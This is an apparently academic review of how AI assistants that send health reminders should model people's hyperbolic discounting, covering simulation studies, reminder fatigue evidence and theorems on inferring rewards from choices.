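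Planning ahead can also prevent unnecessary reminders. In the television example, an assistant using the safe factor predicts that the person will choose television in the far state too. If it plans ahead, though, it waits until the near state to send its reminder, because an earlier one would have worn off by then.

### Chance and effort

Moore and colleagues derive the safe factor for a world without chance or effort, and chance can undermine its guarantee. Suppose television gives a reward of 0.7 after a delay of 3, while recovery comes after a delay of 1 with probability 0.2 and after a delay of 20 otherwise. A person with k = 1 values television at 0.7/4 = 0.175 and recovery at 0.2/2 + 0.8/21 = 0.138, so they choose television. The safe factor gives television a value of 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.0875 and recovery a value of 0.1, nearly all of it from the chance that recovery comes early. The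 model therefore predicts recovery, and the assistant misses an intervention.

The error occurs because the model discounts television's delay too heavily but weights the possible early recovery correctly. It can't happen when television is available on the next step, because both models then give television its full value. At every possible delay t, the safe factor's weight on recovery, 1/(1 + k)^t, is no greater than the person's weight, 1/(1 + kt), so its average over all possible delays is no greater either. At the moment of temptation, when the guarantee matters most, it therefore holds even when the delay before recovery is random.

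Effort is less of a problem. An impatient model discounts the burden of later sessions, but it discounts recovery even more because recovery comes after them. From one step to the next, the hyperbolic weight never falls by a larger proportion than the safe model's weight. Relative to recovery, an earlier session therefore never weighs more heavily on the hyperbolic person than it does in the safe model. So if moves are certain and each step is equally burdensome on both routes, a person will carry on whenever the safe model predicts that they will.

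For example, suppose each of the three sessions before recovery has a burden of 0.05. In the near state, the person with k = 1 now gives in if television's reward is at least 0.16, and an assistant using the safe factor predicts that they will give in if it is at least 0.04. Both thresholds have dropped by about 0.09, and the safe factor's is still lower.

As in the chainworld, effort limits what a reminder can achieve. If each session has a burden of 0.25, even someone who didn't discount would value the path to recovery at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This is less than the usual television reward of 0.4, so the assistant is right to stay silent.

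### How much a reminder achieves

Assuming that a reminder is fully effective protects against missed interventions, as a low discount factor does. Suppose the assistant used the safe factor of 0.5 in the near state but assumed that a reminder raises it only to 0.7. It would predict that the reminded person values recovery at 0.7³, or 0.34, which is less than television's 0.4, so it would consider the reminder useless and stay silent. If a real reminder lowered k from 1 to 0.4, the person would value recovery at 0.45 and carry on. The assistant would therefore have missed a useful intervention even though it used the safe factor.

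With the full-effect assumption, the assistant instead sends reminders that can't work. If a reminder lowers k only to 0.6, the person values recovery at 0.36 and still chooses television. By the formal definition, this reminder is an unnecessary intervention, because an assistant with the correct model wouldn't have sent it. But Moore and colleagues analyse unnecessary interventions only in cases where the person already prefers the goal. Their result that a larger factor reduces unnecessary interventions therefore doesn't cover futile reminders, and a designer can't assume that every extra reminder at least gets the person to recovery.

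Real reminders are likely to fall well short of full effect. The best-supported kind is episodic future thinking, in which people imagine a future event in detail. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) report in *A fragile effect* that it reliably reduces discounting, and they tested whether recalling personal memories does the same. In their first experiment, recall reduced discounting when measured by the area under the discount curve, a common measure, but not when measured by the hyperbolic model. In a second, recall made no significant difference compared with counting. An assistant's reminders of past successes might therefore not change k at all, and the assistant can't learn this from its failures as long as it keeps assuming full effect.

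### Weighing the two errors

Moore and colleagues consider a missed intervention worse than an unnecessary one, because a miss means the person doesn't reach their goal, while an unnecessary reminder only annoys them. Their optimisation problem goes as far as allowing any number of unnecessary reminders to avoid a single miss. An assistant that sent a reminder at every step would also satisfy the condition on misses, so choosing between assistants that satisfy it depends on how much weight unnecessary reminders get.

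The assistant's rewards imply a more moderate trade-off. Success is worth 2 more than failure and a reminder has a penalty of 0.1, so a reminder is worth sending if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it will turn failure into success. With the penalty of 0.2 from the appendix, the chance has to be at least 10 per cent. These numbers justify erring towards reminders, but not sending one in a state where the person almost never gives in. A designer who can estimate the probabilities could use such a threshold directly, without requiring that the model never miss a case where the person gives in.

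The right penalty depends on how reminders affect people over time. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement in mHealth-Prompted Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring*, analysed a trial in which 488 patients with high blood pressure received text messages asking them to measure it, either daily or weekly, for a year. Only 10.5 per cent of the daily group responded consistently, compared with 21.6 per cent of the weekly group. The daily group may have tired of the messages, but because they received seven times as many, they still sent more readings. Judging by the response rates, the average patient sent about one reading a week in the daily group and one every three weeks in the weekly group.

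The change in blood pressure didn't differ between the groups, so the extra messages seem to have had little effect on health. The comparison is imperfect, because patients in the weekly group also received up to two follow-up messages when they didn't respond. The messages also asked for a measurement and didn't try to change how patients weighed the future. The trial is some evidence that frequent messages don't make people stop responding altogether, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

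*Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* reviews health apps that adapt their support to the moment. Adolescents and young adults consulted for the review described a stronger effect, saying that frequent, intrusive notifications contributed to people giving up on such apps. The reviewed studies rarely measured notification fatigue, so its size is unknown.

If people tire of reminders, the two kinds of error are connected, because an unnecessary reminder today can make a necessary one fail next week. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes how Oralytics, an algorithm that prompts people to brush their teeth, can account for this. The algorithm's reward includes a penalty for the delayed harm of a prompt. One part of the penalty applies to anyone who has received too many prompts in the past week, and the other applies to people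 who have had many prompts and are already brushing well. A prompt to someone who is doing well can therefore carry a higher penalty than the same prompt to someone who is struggling. Moore and colleagues use a constant penalty, so their assistant underestimates the harm of unnecessary reminders if people tire of them.

A limit on the number of reminders has a similar effect, since each unnecessary reminder uses up one that the person may need later. In the chess study *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), an assistant that could correct only a few moves helped players more if it took into account how they would play afterwards than if it recommended the best move. The advantage was greater for weaker and average players, and it shrank as corrections became more frequent. Discounting doesn't cause chess mistakes, but the result suggests that an accurate model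 of the person matters most when the assistant can seldom intervene. A safe factor that predicts the person will give in at almost every step would then be a poor guide to which steps matter.

Too much help can also do harm that a count of annoying messages doesn't capture. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that an assistant that intervenes too much may become paternalistic or make people dependent on it, while one that intervenes too little leaves them unsupported. If a person recovers with a reminder before every session, neither they nor the assistant learns which sessions they would have done without one. This may be acceptable for a six-week physiotherapy course, but it is a more serious drawback if the person has to keep exercising for years after they stop using the app.

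### Whether the person wants the goal

Both kinds of error count as errors only if the person wants to recover. This is true by definition in the model, because the goal has the largest reward in the person's own MDP, but in practice the designer has to establish it. Nofshin takes the goal to be the one that people state, such as rehabilitating an injury. But a patient may have named that goal to satisfy a doctor, or may have changed their mind since. If they now prefer to spend their evenings watching television, the reminders that the model counts as necessary are mistakes.

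Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss this problem for assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. The law interprets that duty in two ways: following the person's instructions, or using one's own judgement to serve their best interests. Benthall and Shekman suggest that correcting inconsistent preferences could be a legitimate part of the second. An assistant might infer what a person values while assuming one level of patience, then advise them as if they were more patient. The physiotherapy assistant does something similar when it keeps the person's rewards and raises their discount factor.

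The justification for reminders is stronger for a hyperbolic person than for an exponential one. For someone with k = 1, a reminder in the near state supports a preference they had four steps earlier. An exponential discounter with the safe factor of 0.5 prefers television in both states, so a reminder opposes a preference they have always had, and the only ground for sending it is the view that people ought to be more patient. The safe factor may thus lead the assistant to send the right reminders, but the person it describes gives the designer little reason to send them.

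The designer therefore needs evidence about the person's wishes from outside the exponential model. One option is to ask people before the course begins, when both rewards are still far away, whether they want reminders later. A person who discounts hyperbolically and prefers recovery at that point has a reason to agree. Someone who refuses may be naive about how they will feel when the television is near, or may not value recovery as much as the designer assumed. The assistant can't tell which from the refusal alone, whatever discount factor it uses.

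## Simulations comparing exponential and hyperbolic models of the person

The safe factor's guarantee applies to an assistant that already knows where each of the person's actions leads. A health app has to learn this while it is helping. Moore and colleagues simulated assistants in this position, and those with an exponential model of the person earned more reward than one with a hyperbolic model. This is surprising because every simulated person discounted hyperbolically and the hyperbolic assistant knew their exact k, but some details of the comparison favoured the exponential models.

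### The simulated people and their tasks

Moore and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states each. The person has two actions in every state, each action always leads to the same next state, and the person can reach both end states from anywhere. The goal gives a reward of 1, the distractor gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.5, and each step has a burden between 0.01 and 0.5. The person's k is between 0.1 and 5 per step. A reminder lowers k for one step by between 0.09 and its full value.

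The simulated people choose with a little noise, using a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.02. If one action is worth 0.1 more to them than the other, they take it more than 99 per cent of the time, but if it is worth 0.02 more, they take it 73 per cent of the time.

The assistant receives the rewards and penalties given earlier. It learns over 100 episodes, and Moore and colleagues ran every task five times. The assistant estimates the transitions by counting which state followed each action, then plans as if these estimates were correct. To keep exploring, it decides at random in a tenth of cases whether to send a reminder.

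| Assistant | Transitions | Model of the person | Assumed effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Known | Hyperbolic, true k | True effect |
| Hyperbolic | Learned | Average over 500 sampled factors, true k | True effect |
| Hyperbolic with known transitions | Known | Average over 500 sampled factors, true k | True effect |
| Safe factor | Learned | Exponential, 1/(1+k) | Full effect |
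| Mean-hazard factor | Learned | Exponential, exp(−k) | Full effect |
| Safe factor plus 0.2 | Learned | Exponential, capped at 0.99 | Full effect |
| Learned factor | Learned | Exponential, factor estimated during the task | Estimated during the task |
| Always intervening | Not needed | None | Not needed |

The oracle shows the best result an assistant could achieve. The hyperbolic assistant averages over exponential models, as Fedus and colleagues do. The assistant with an extra 0.2 tests whether the safe factor is lower than necessary.

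### What the simulations found

The hyperbolic assistant predicted the person's values better than the exponential assistants, both with and without a reminder, but it missed more interventions and earned less reward. Moore and colleagues explain that it rarely misjudged people, but when it did, it tended to predict that they would choose the goal when they were about to choose the distractor.

When Moore and colleagues gave the hyperbolic assistant the true transitions, it matched the oracle. Its weaker performance without them therefore comes from what it has to learn about the task, not from hyperbolic discounting. The researchers also tried to improve the average by using between 5 and 2,000 samples and four other ways of computing it. None of these did as well as the safe factor, and they all took far more computation.

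A short calculation suggests why. For a person with k = 1, averaging over 500 random discount factors gives a reward three steps away a value of 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.013. If the assistant wrongly believes the reward is two steps away, it gets 0.33, an error of about 0.08. More samples reduce the sampling error but not this larger one. A different hyperbolic method, such as the time-dependent weights of Moghimi and colleagues, would still rely on the same estimated transitions.

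The assistant that always intervenes never misses an intervention, but its rate of unnecessary ones was 0.8. Since it sends a reminder at every step, this implies that the oracle would have sent no reminder in about four out of five decisions. The rate of unnecessary interventions was 0.075 for the mean-hazard factor and lower still for the safe factor. Both factors missed few interventions, as the theory predicts, even though the simulations included burden, noisy choices and unknown transitions.

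The safe factor's lead over the mean-hazard factor grew with k, to roughly 0.1 per episode, about the penalty for one reminder. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between the two factors. But that difference is largest at a k of about 2.5, where the factors are 0.29 and 0.08, and shrinks at higher k. The ratio between them is a better explanation, because it keeps growing, from 1.4 at k = 1 to 25 at k = 5. The ratio also compounds over a gap of several steps, because the model multiplies the factor by itself.

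For the smallest values of k, the mean-hazard factor did slightly better. Moore and colleagues consider this less relevant, since farsighted people seldom need help with distant goals. But even farsighted people can need help if the goal is distant enough. Someone with k = 0.1 values a recovery 30 steps away at 0.25, so they would still give in to television with a reward of 0.4.

Adding 0.2 to the safe factor led to more missed interventions and less reward. This is only a mild test of a higher factor, because the larger value is still conservative in many states. For example, the larger value is 0.37 for a person with k = 5, and any factor up to 0.40 is conservative for that person if the distractor is on the next step and the goal is three steps beyond it.

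The main results held when Moore and colleagues made the transitions random, with up to a 40 per cent chance that an action led somewhere unexpected. They also held when the simulated people chose without noise, except that the hyperbolic assistant fell short of the oracle even with the true transitions. This happened because small errors in the assistant's values changed which action it ranked first.

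The bias from averaging over different plans could cause such errors. In the earlier example, a person can quit for 0.13 or continue, which is worth 0.125 to them but 0.1315 according to the average. Without noise, the person always quits, but the model always predicts they will continue. With a temperature of 0.02, the person continues 44 per cent of the time and the model predicts 52 per cent, so the error is small. The noise in the main experiments made the averaging method look more accurate than it would be for someone who always takes the better option.

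### Bias and variance

Moore and colleagues attribute the exponential models' success to a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain however much data the assistant had, and variance is the error that comes from seeing only a small random sample. An exponential model of a hyperbolic person is biased, but they argue that it has less variance and so helps people reach their goals sooner, while requiring more reminders in the long run.

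Similar trade-offs are well known for programs that plan for themselves. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), programs that planned with learned transitions did best with a discount factor somewhat lower than the one used to score them, and the best factor rose as they saw more data. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same pattern for programs that learn a series of related tasks.

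*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows algebraically how a lower discount factor helps. Planning with a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.9 gives the same values as keeping 0.9 and reducing every estimated transition probability by a third, as if the missing third led to a state with no reward. The program therefore relies less on its estimates of later states. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as a form of regularization, which means restraining a model so that it doesn't fit scarce data too closely.

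The size of the benefit depends on the task. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), variance is low when actions hardly affect what happens next, because a wrong choice then makes little difference. In the tasks of Moore and colleagues, each action leads to one particular state, so mistakes about transitions can matter a lot.

However, those programs lower their own discount factor to plan better. The assistant instead uses the factor to predict another person, who knows the transitions and whose behaviour doesn't change when the assistant simplifies its model. In this role, an exponential model isn't necessarily less sensitive to errors. For k = 1, if the assistant thinks recovery is two steps away when it is three, it overvalues recovery by 0.125 under the safe factor, but by only 0.083 under the hyperbola.

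The safe factor's pessimism may explain the results better. Suppose television has a reward of 0.3 in the near state. A person with k = 1 values recovery at 0.25 and chooses television. If the assistant believes recovery is one step closer than it is, the hyperbolic model gives it a value of 0.33, and the assistant doesn't send a reminder. With the same mistake, the safe factor gives 0.25, so the assistant still sends one. The mistake changes the safe factor's values more, but they start so far below the person's that a moderate error doesn't change the prediction.

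An error in the other direction can make either assistant send an unneeded reminder, which is a far smaller loss for it than a missed intervention. A pessimistic model therefore protects the assistant against the worse mistake. The variance and pessimism explanations are compatible, since a prediction that seldom changes has low variance. But they suggest different remedies, because a designer can also make a hyperbolic model pessimistic.

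In the main experiments, every action always has the same result, so the assistant learns it from a single observation. It lacks information only about actions that the person hasn't taken. The term "variance" can therefore also mislead, because it suggests an error that averages out as observations accumulate. The assistant's random reminders help only a little, because they switch the person between just two ways of behaving. If the person avoids an action both with and without a reminder, the assistant may know nothing about it even after 100 episodes. Having the person try each action once might then help more than many more episodes of ordinary use.

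### How the set-up may have favoured the exponential models

The three assistants with fixed factors assume that a reminder works fully, while the hyperbolic assistant uses the reminder's true effect, which is usually smaller. The comparison therefore changes both the discounting model and the assumed effect of a reminder. Using the true effect gives the hyperbolic assistant a second way to miss an intervention, even though it sounds like an advantage.

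In the near state, the earlier reminder that lowers k from 1 to 0.4 is enough to get the person past the television. But if the hyperbolic assistant overestimates the distance to recovery by one step, it calculates that the reminded person values recovery at only 0.38, less than television's 0.4, so it doesn't send the reminder. An assistant that assumes the reminder has its full effect sends it regardless. The hyperbolic assistant can therefore miss an intervention whether it underestimates or overertimates the distance, while the others still send the reminder here when they overestimate it.

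Moore and colleagues could separate the influence of the discount curve's shape from that of the assumption about reminders by giving the hyperbolic assistant the full-effect assumption and giving the safe factor a realistic one. If the hyperbolic assistant then caught up, the assumption about reminders would explain the result, and the curve's shape would matter little. The assistant with the learned factor is some evidence against that explanation, because it did better than the hyperbolic one without assuming full effect. But it can compensate for wrong transitions by lowering its factor after wrongly predicting that someone will reach the goal. The hyperbolic assistant can't do this because its k is fixed.

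Moore and colleagues also did not test a deliberately cautious hyperbolic model. A designer could build one by doubling k when predicting the person's choices. In the example with a television reward of 0.3, a k of 2 and the mistaken distance give recovery a value of only 0.2, so the assistant sends the reminder. The assistant could also keep several plausible sets of transitions and intervene if the person gives in under even a few of them. If such a model did as well as the safe factor, caution would explain the exponential model's advantage. The exponential model would still save computation, but it would not help people more.

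Every episode also starts in a state where the oracle sends a reminder, because otherwise, Moore and colleagues say, the outcome wouldn't depend on the assistant. This makes the differences between assistants easier to see, but it exaggerates how often people need help, and therefore how often caution is useful. Users of a real app would exercise without a reminder on some days, and on those days a cautious assistant can only lose reward.

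An exponential model beats the hyperbolic one as long as it sends fewer than 20 unnecessary reminders for each missed intervention it avoids, using the main text's penalty of 0.1, or fewer than 10 using the appendix's penalty of 0.2. Including ordinary days would bring it closer to either limit. A higher penalty would reduce the exponential models' lead over the hyperbolic one if they send more reminders, but it would increase the safe factor's lead over the mean-hazard factor. The ranking of those two factors is therefore more secure than the result that exponential models beat hyperbolic ones.

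The confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 5,000 runs were independent, although each task has five runs. At worst, the correct intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide.

Another simplification may instead have helped the hyperbolic assistant, which was given the person's exact k, as were the assistants with fixed factors. Questionnaires measure k imprecisely, and Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, found that the same person's discounting varies systematically when an experimenter measures it repeatedly. As shown earlier, a hyperbolic model that puts k at 0.4 instead of 1 misses the intervention in the near state. The safe factor calculated from the same wrong k is 0.71, which gives recovery a value of 0.36, less than television's 0.4, so the assistant still sends the reminder. With noisy estimates of k, the safe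 factor's lead over the hyperbolic model might therefore grow. The learned factor, which doesn't need k, would also do better by comparison.

### Learning the factor during the task

Over the first 40 episodes, the assistant earned more with the safe factor than with the learned factor when the goal was close, but this lead shrank as the goal got farther away. Moore and colleagues explain that only a very impatient person prefers the distractor when the goal is a few steps away, so a low factor fits the choices there. When the goal is farther away, a higher factor fits better, and the learning assistant finds one. They suggest starting with the safe factor and moving to a more likely one as data accumulate.

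The goals in these simulations are close. Moore and colleagues group them by distances of two, three, four, and five or more steps, while a six-week physiotherapy course with one decision a day has 42. The safe factor's early lead may therefore not carry over to such a course unless the designer raises the factor to reflect the longer distance.

Learning a discount factor is difficult when people change their minds, because no single factor fits both of the person's choices in the television example. The estimate depends on which state the assistant has observed more often. If it has mostly seen people set out, it will expect them to finish and may not remind them when they need it.

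Using a separate discount factor for each stage of the task could solve this problem, whereas collecting more data does not. The assistant would then have even fewer observations for each factor, so a designer might pool users' information about the later stages, which users who quit early never reach.

### A machine that learns k from being overridden

A hyperbolic model performed better in a study of teams in which a machine proposes actions and a person can overrule it. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) simulated a person who has asked a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance the person prefers the vegan restaurant, but once the shop is close, they take control and stop for a doughnut. A route two steps longer avoids the temptation.

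The car proposes one move at a time, and the person either allows it or overrides it. Overriding takes some effort, so the person does it only if the value they place on their preferred move exceeds the value of the proposed one by more than this effort. The car is given the map and the person's rewards, but not their k or the effort. It starts with 2,000 combinations of k and effort and discards those that don't fit the person's responses. To predict the responses, it averages over exponential models, as Moore and colleagues' hyperbolic assistant does.

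| Person's k | Effort of overriding | Result after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Any level tested | Shortest route to the vegan restaurant |
| 2 or more | 0.2 or less | Person overrides and stops for a doughnut |
| 2 or more | Between 0.21 and 0.4 | Detour to the vegan restaurant |
| 2 or more | 0.4 or more | Shortest route to the vegan restaurant |

In the medium-effort case, the car first tries the shortest route and the person overrides it. The car then revises its beliefs and takes the detour in later episodes, and the person accepts this. The outcome for the person improves greatly.

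The car has the map, so this study resembles the condition in which Moore and colleagues' hyperbolic assistant also matched the oracle, and the two studies don't contradict each other. The car's estimation problem is also easier. It doesn't need the exact value of k, because everyone with a k of 2 or more behaves the same way on this map, and a single override can rule out many combinations. Moore and colleagues' assistant has the value of k but must learn the transitions one at a time.

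A pessimistic model is also less attractive for the car than for an assistant that sends reminders, because either error the car can make is worse than one extra reminder. If the car wrongly predicts that the person will give in, it makes an unnecessary detour and the person arrives later. If it underestimates the person's resistance, they override it and the car incurs a penalty.

However, Çelikok and colleagues don't test an exponential model of the person, so the study doesn't show that the car needs a hyperbolic one. An exponential model might also lead the car to take the detour. If the person's discount factor is low, a distant doughnut is worth too little to justify the effort of overriding the car, but a nearby one is worth enough. The person would then accept the detour early on but take control next to the shop, even though their preferences never reverse. The exponential model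 can reproduce this behaviour only because overriding the car takes a fixed effort.

Another of their experiments suggests how an assistant could learn transitions faster. In a task about finding food and maintaining a shelter, the machine overestimates how often moves fail, while the person knows the true rate. The machine learns the person's model from their overrides and soon performs almost as well as the person would alone. A machine that ignores the person does very badly because the person keeps overriding it.

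Moore and colleagues' simulated people also know their tasks, so their choices contain information about where actions lead. If a very impatient person walks past a distractor, the goal is probably close. The assistants don't use this information, because they estimate transitions only from the ones they observe. A hyperbolic assistant that did use it might make fewer mistakes in early episodes, but it would rely more on its model of the person, so a wrong k could also make its transition estimates wrong.

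### Trials with real users

Moore and colleagues and Çelikok and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated people. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, people discount exactly hyperbolically, know where every action leads, and respond to the hundredth reminder as they did to the first. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated interventions lose their effect in practice, but leave this out of their framework to keep it simple. If reminders become less effective with repetition, performance would drop most for the assistants that send the most, and the safe factor's lead over the hyperbolic model could shrink or disappear. If people don't discount hyperbolically, a low rate of missed interventions in these simulations would be weak evidence that an assistant would miss few with real people.

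Nofshin chose language learning for the first test of the framework with real people because, like physiotherapy, it is hard at first and its benefits come late. It also makes recruiting participants easier than physiotherapy would. The publication list on Nofshin's website did not include the study in November 2025, and no results seem to have appeared since. Nobody seems to have repeated Moore and colleagues' comparison either, in simulation or with people. A positive result in language learning would support the framework as a whole but would not show which discount curve the assistant should use.

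Researchers have tested other assistants that decide when to help. In 2026, Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, described one that chooses whether to give a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold its answer. It takes into account the person's view of their own skill, how much they like to think problems through, and the AI's confidence. Participants in two online experiments used it to choose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. The assistant doesn't model discounting, and its users weren't trying to keep up an exercise programme themselves. Chatbots and apps that guide people through episodic future thinking are closer to the reminders in the simulations, but their developers have so far focused on usability.

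A direct test would randomly assign users to assistants that differ only in their discount model and make the same assumption about how well reminders work. It would need many participants, because the assistants would often make the same decision. If 50 per cent of users reached their goal with one model and 55 per cent with the other, a trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Norwegian exercise study had 68 patients. A smaller trial could randomise whether to send a reminder each time the two models disagree. It would measure whether people needed help at those moments, but not which assistant helps more people recover.

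## Inferring what a person wants from their choices

An assistant needs to estimate how much a person values recovery to time its reminders, and may also need this estimate to judge whether a more demanding programme would be worth the effort. It often has to make the estimate from the person's choices, a task researchers call reward inference. The main technical form of this task is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers rewards that would explain a person's policy. The program needs a model of how rewards lead to choices, and if that model is wrong about discounting, the inferred rewards will be wrong too.

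Accurate predictions don't rule out such mistakes. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict every cigarette correctly and still infer that this person doesn't mind smoking.

### The television example with an unknown reward

Suppose the assistant knows that television is worth 0.4 to the person but doesn't know the reward for recovery, R. The assistant sees the person choose television in the near state and recovery in the far state. With the correct hyperbolic model (k = 1), the near choice implies that R/4 is less than 0.4, so R is below 1.6. The far choice implies that R/8 is more than 0.08, so R is above 0.64. The true value, 1, lies between these limits.

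An exponential model compares 0.4 with Rγ³ in both states. The near choice requires R to be at most 0.4/γ³, and the far choice requires it to be at least 0.4/γ³. Only R = 0.4/γ³ satisfies both conditions, and this value depends entirely on the discount factor the designer assumed.

| Model of the person | Near choice implies | Far choice implies | Estimate of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | At most 1.6 | At least 0.64 | 0.64 to 1.6 |
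| Mean-hazard factor, 0.37 | At most 8.0 | At least 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Safe factor, 0.5 | At most 3.2 | At least 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Patient factor, 0.9 | At most 0.55 | At least 0.55 | 0.55 |

These differences can change the assistant's advice. Suppose an intensive programme guarantees recovery but has a total burden of 2. By the person's own rewards, without discounting, it would leave them worse off by 1, but an assistant that had inferred a reward of 3.2 would recommend it. If the burden were 0.7, the programme would be worthwhile, but an assistant that had inferred a reward of 0.55 would advise against it.

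The hyperbolic estimate also depends on k, but less strongly. For any k above 0, some range of rewards fits both choices. With k = 0.5, the range is 0.6 to 1, and with k = 2 it is 0.67 to 2.8. The lower limit always lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so a wrong k mainly affects the upper limit.

### Treating a choice as noise

In practice, most programs allow for some noise in people's choices, so an exponential model can attribute one of the two choices to noise. R can then be anything below 0.4/γ³ if that is the far choice, or anything above 0.4/γ³ if it is the near choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lower range includes values below 0.4, which would mean that the person wants to recover less than they want to watch television.

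A program that weighs the two choices by their probability arrives at an estimate somewhere in between. Suppose its data contain each choice equally often and it uses the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.02, as in the simulations by Moore and colleagues. With the safe factor, the most likely reward is about 2.7. The program treats the far choice as mostly random, because it calculates that both rewards are worth almost nothing from so far away. It gives the person only a 45 per cent chance of choosing recovery there, although they choose it every time. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate is 0.54 and the program predicts nearly even odds in both states.

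Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't change these estimates, but changing the assumed amount of noise does. Raising the assumed temperature from 0.02 to 0.1, for example, lowers the estimate with the safe factor from 2.7 to 0.53.

### The café and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues built a program that infers a person's preferences and biases together. Given the observed choices, it calculates the probability of each of many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how noisily they choose, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. The person makes these choices in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

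In one episode, the person takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A simple liking for doughnuts can't explain this, because the shop's other branch was closer to the starting point. The program infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. The same reasoning puts recovery between 0.64 and 1.6.

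A second test used three episodes in which the person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the detour that avoids temptation. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. When its model left out time inconsistency, the program inferred a preference for doughnuts, treated the detour as noise, and made vague predictions about later choices.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. This is weak evidence that people reason like the program. The paper's margin of error includes an even split, and the 95 per cent margin would be twice as wide, at about 14 percentage points, if each participant gave one answer. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnut shop.

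Other explanations can also be more plausible than temptation. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain single episodes without background, they cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. For example, someone might have passed the first doughnut shop because they didn't know it was open. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits the episode only if the two rewards lie within a narrow range. When people had already seen the person go to the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation. An assistant would likewise need some history to attribute a lapse to present bias.

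All these comparisons use human judgement as the standard, and people can be wrong about what someone else wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

### How far a wrong factor can mislead

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. They measure the error by how differently two sets of rewards rank all possible policies. To do this, they remove differences that can't affect the ranking, scale both sets of rewards to the same size, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the two sets of rewards are unrelated.

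The theorem applies when the person and the model both discount exponentially but with different factors, and when the person's actions affect what happens next in at least one state. It covers people who choose optimally or with the usual kinds of noise. It also assumes that the program must consider every possible reward function. Under these conditions, no method can guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the two factors are.

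The proof relies on rewards that work like a loan. Suppose a certain step brings an extra 9 now and an extra loss of 10 on the following step. For someone with a factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so they behave the same whether or not their rewards include it. For someone with a factor of 0.8, it is worth 9 − 8 = 1. Now take two people with a factor of 0.9, one whose rewards include an enormous loan of this kind and one whose rewards include its mirror image, an extra loss now and a gain later. They behave identically, so a program that assumes a factor of 0.8 has to make the same estimate for both. But judged with a factor of 0.8, their rewards rank policies in nearly opposite ways, and no single estimate can be closer than about 0.5 to both. A smaller difference between the factors only requires a larger loan. (If we judge by the true factor instead, a similar argument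 works with loans that are neutral under the assumed one.)

This is a worst case, and a single pair of strange reward functions can produce it. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer may be able to avoid the problem by allowing only some reward functions, provided the true one is among them. In physiotherapy, a designer might assume that every session is equally burdensome and that the only large reward comes at the end, which rules out such loans. A wrong factor can still do harm under restrictions like these. The television example has only one unknown reward, and the safe factor more than triples the estimate of it.

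In their framework, a wrong assumption about the amount of noise is harmless if the rest of the model is correct, because it only scales all rewards by the same factor. It mattered in the television example because the discounting was also wrong and the reward for television was fixed. The 2024 theorem doesn't cover the case where the program models a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds in that case.

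### When the discounting model is correct

Even with the right hyperbolic model, the assistant may be unable to work out what would be best for the person if they were more patient or more consistent. To do so, it would have to use the inferred rewards with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that the person's choices may not contain enough information for this, no matter how many choices the assistant observes.

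Their results cover naive, sophisticated and committed planners who choose with softmax noise, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. As in the earlier theorem, any reward function is possible. Suppose the person's actions in such a task affect the chance of reaching some later state before the end. Then for any reward function, there is another that leads to exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under an exponential factor γ, unless γ equals the person's weight on a reward one step away. For someone who discounts hyperbolically, that weight is 1/(1 + k), which is the safe factor.

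This is only a limited point in favour of the safe factor, because another of their theorems shows that, with three or more states, some tasks have the same problem under any exponential factor. We can construct an example for k = 1 in which the person can leave a three-step task before the first or second step, but not later. We add a loss of 1 to the first step, a loss of 6 to the second and a gain of 12 to the third. At the start, these changes are worth −1 − 6/2 + 12/3 = 0 to the person. After the first step, the remaining changes are worth −6 + 12/2 = 0. The person therefore starts and continues in the same cases as before, and the assistant can't tell whether the changes are part of the person's rewards.

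Under the safe factor of 0.5, however, the changes are worth −1 − 3 + 3 = −1, and without discounting they are worth 5. If they were 100 times larger, they would determine whether the task is worth doing. So an assistant with a perfect model of this person's impatience still couldn't tell whether a patient version of them should finish the task. It would need other evidence, such as what the person says about how unpleasant the second step is.

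### Milder results

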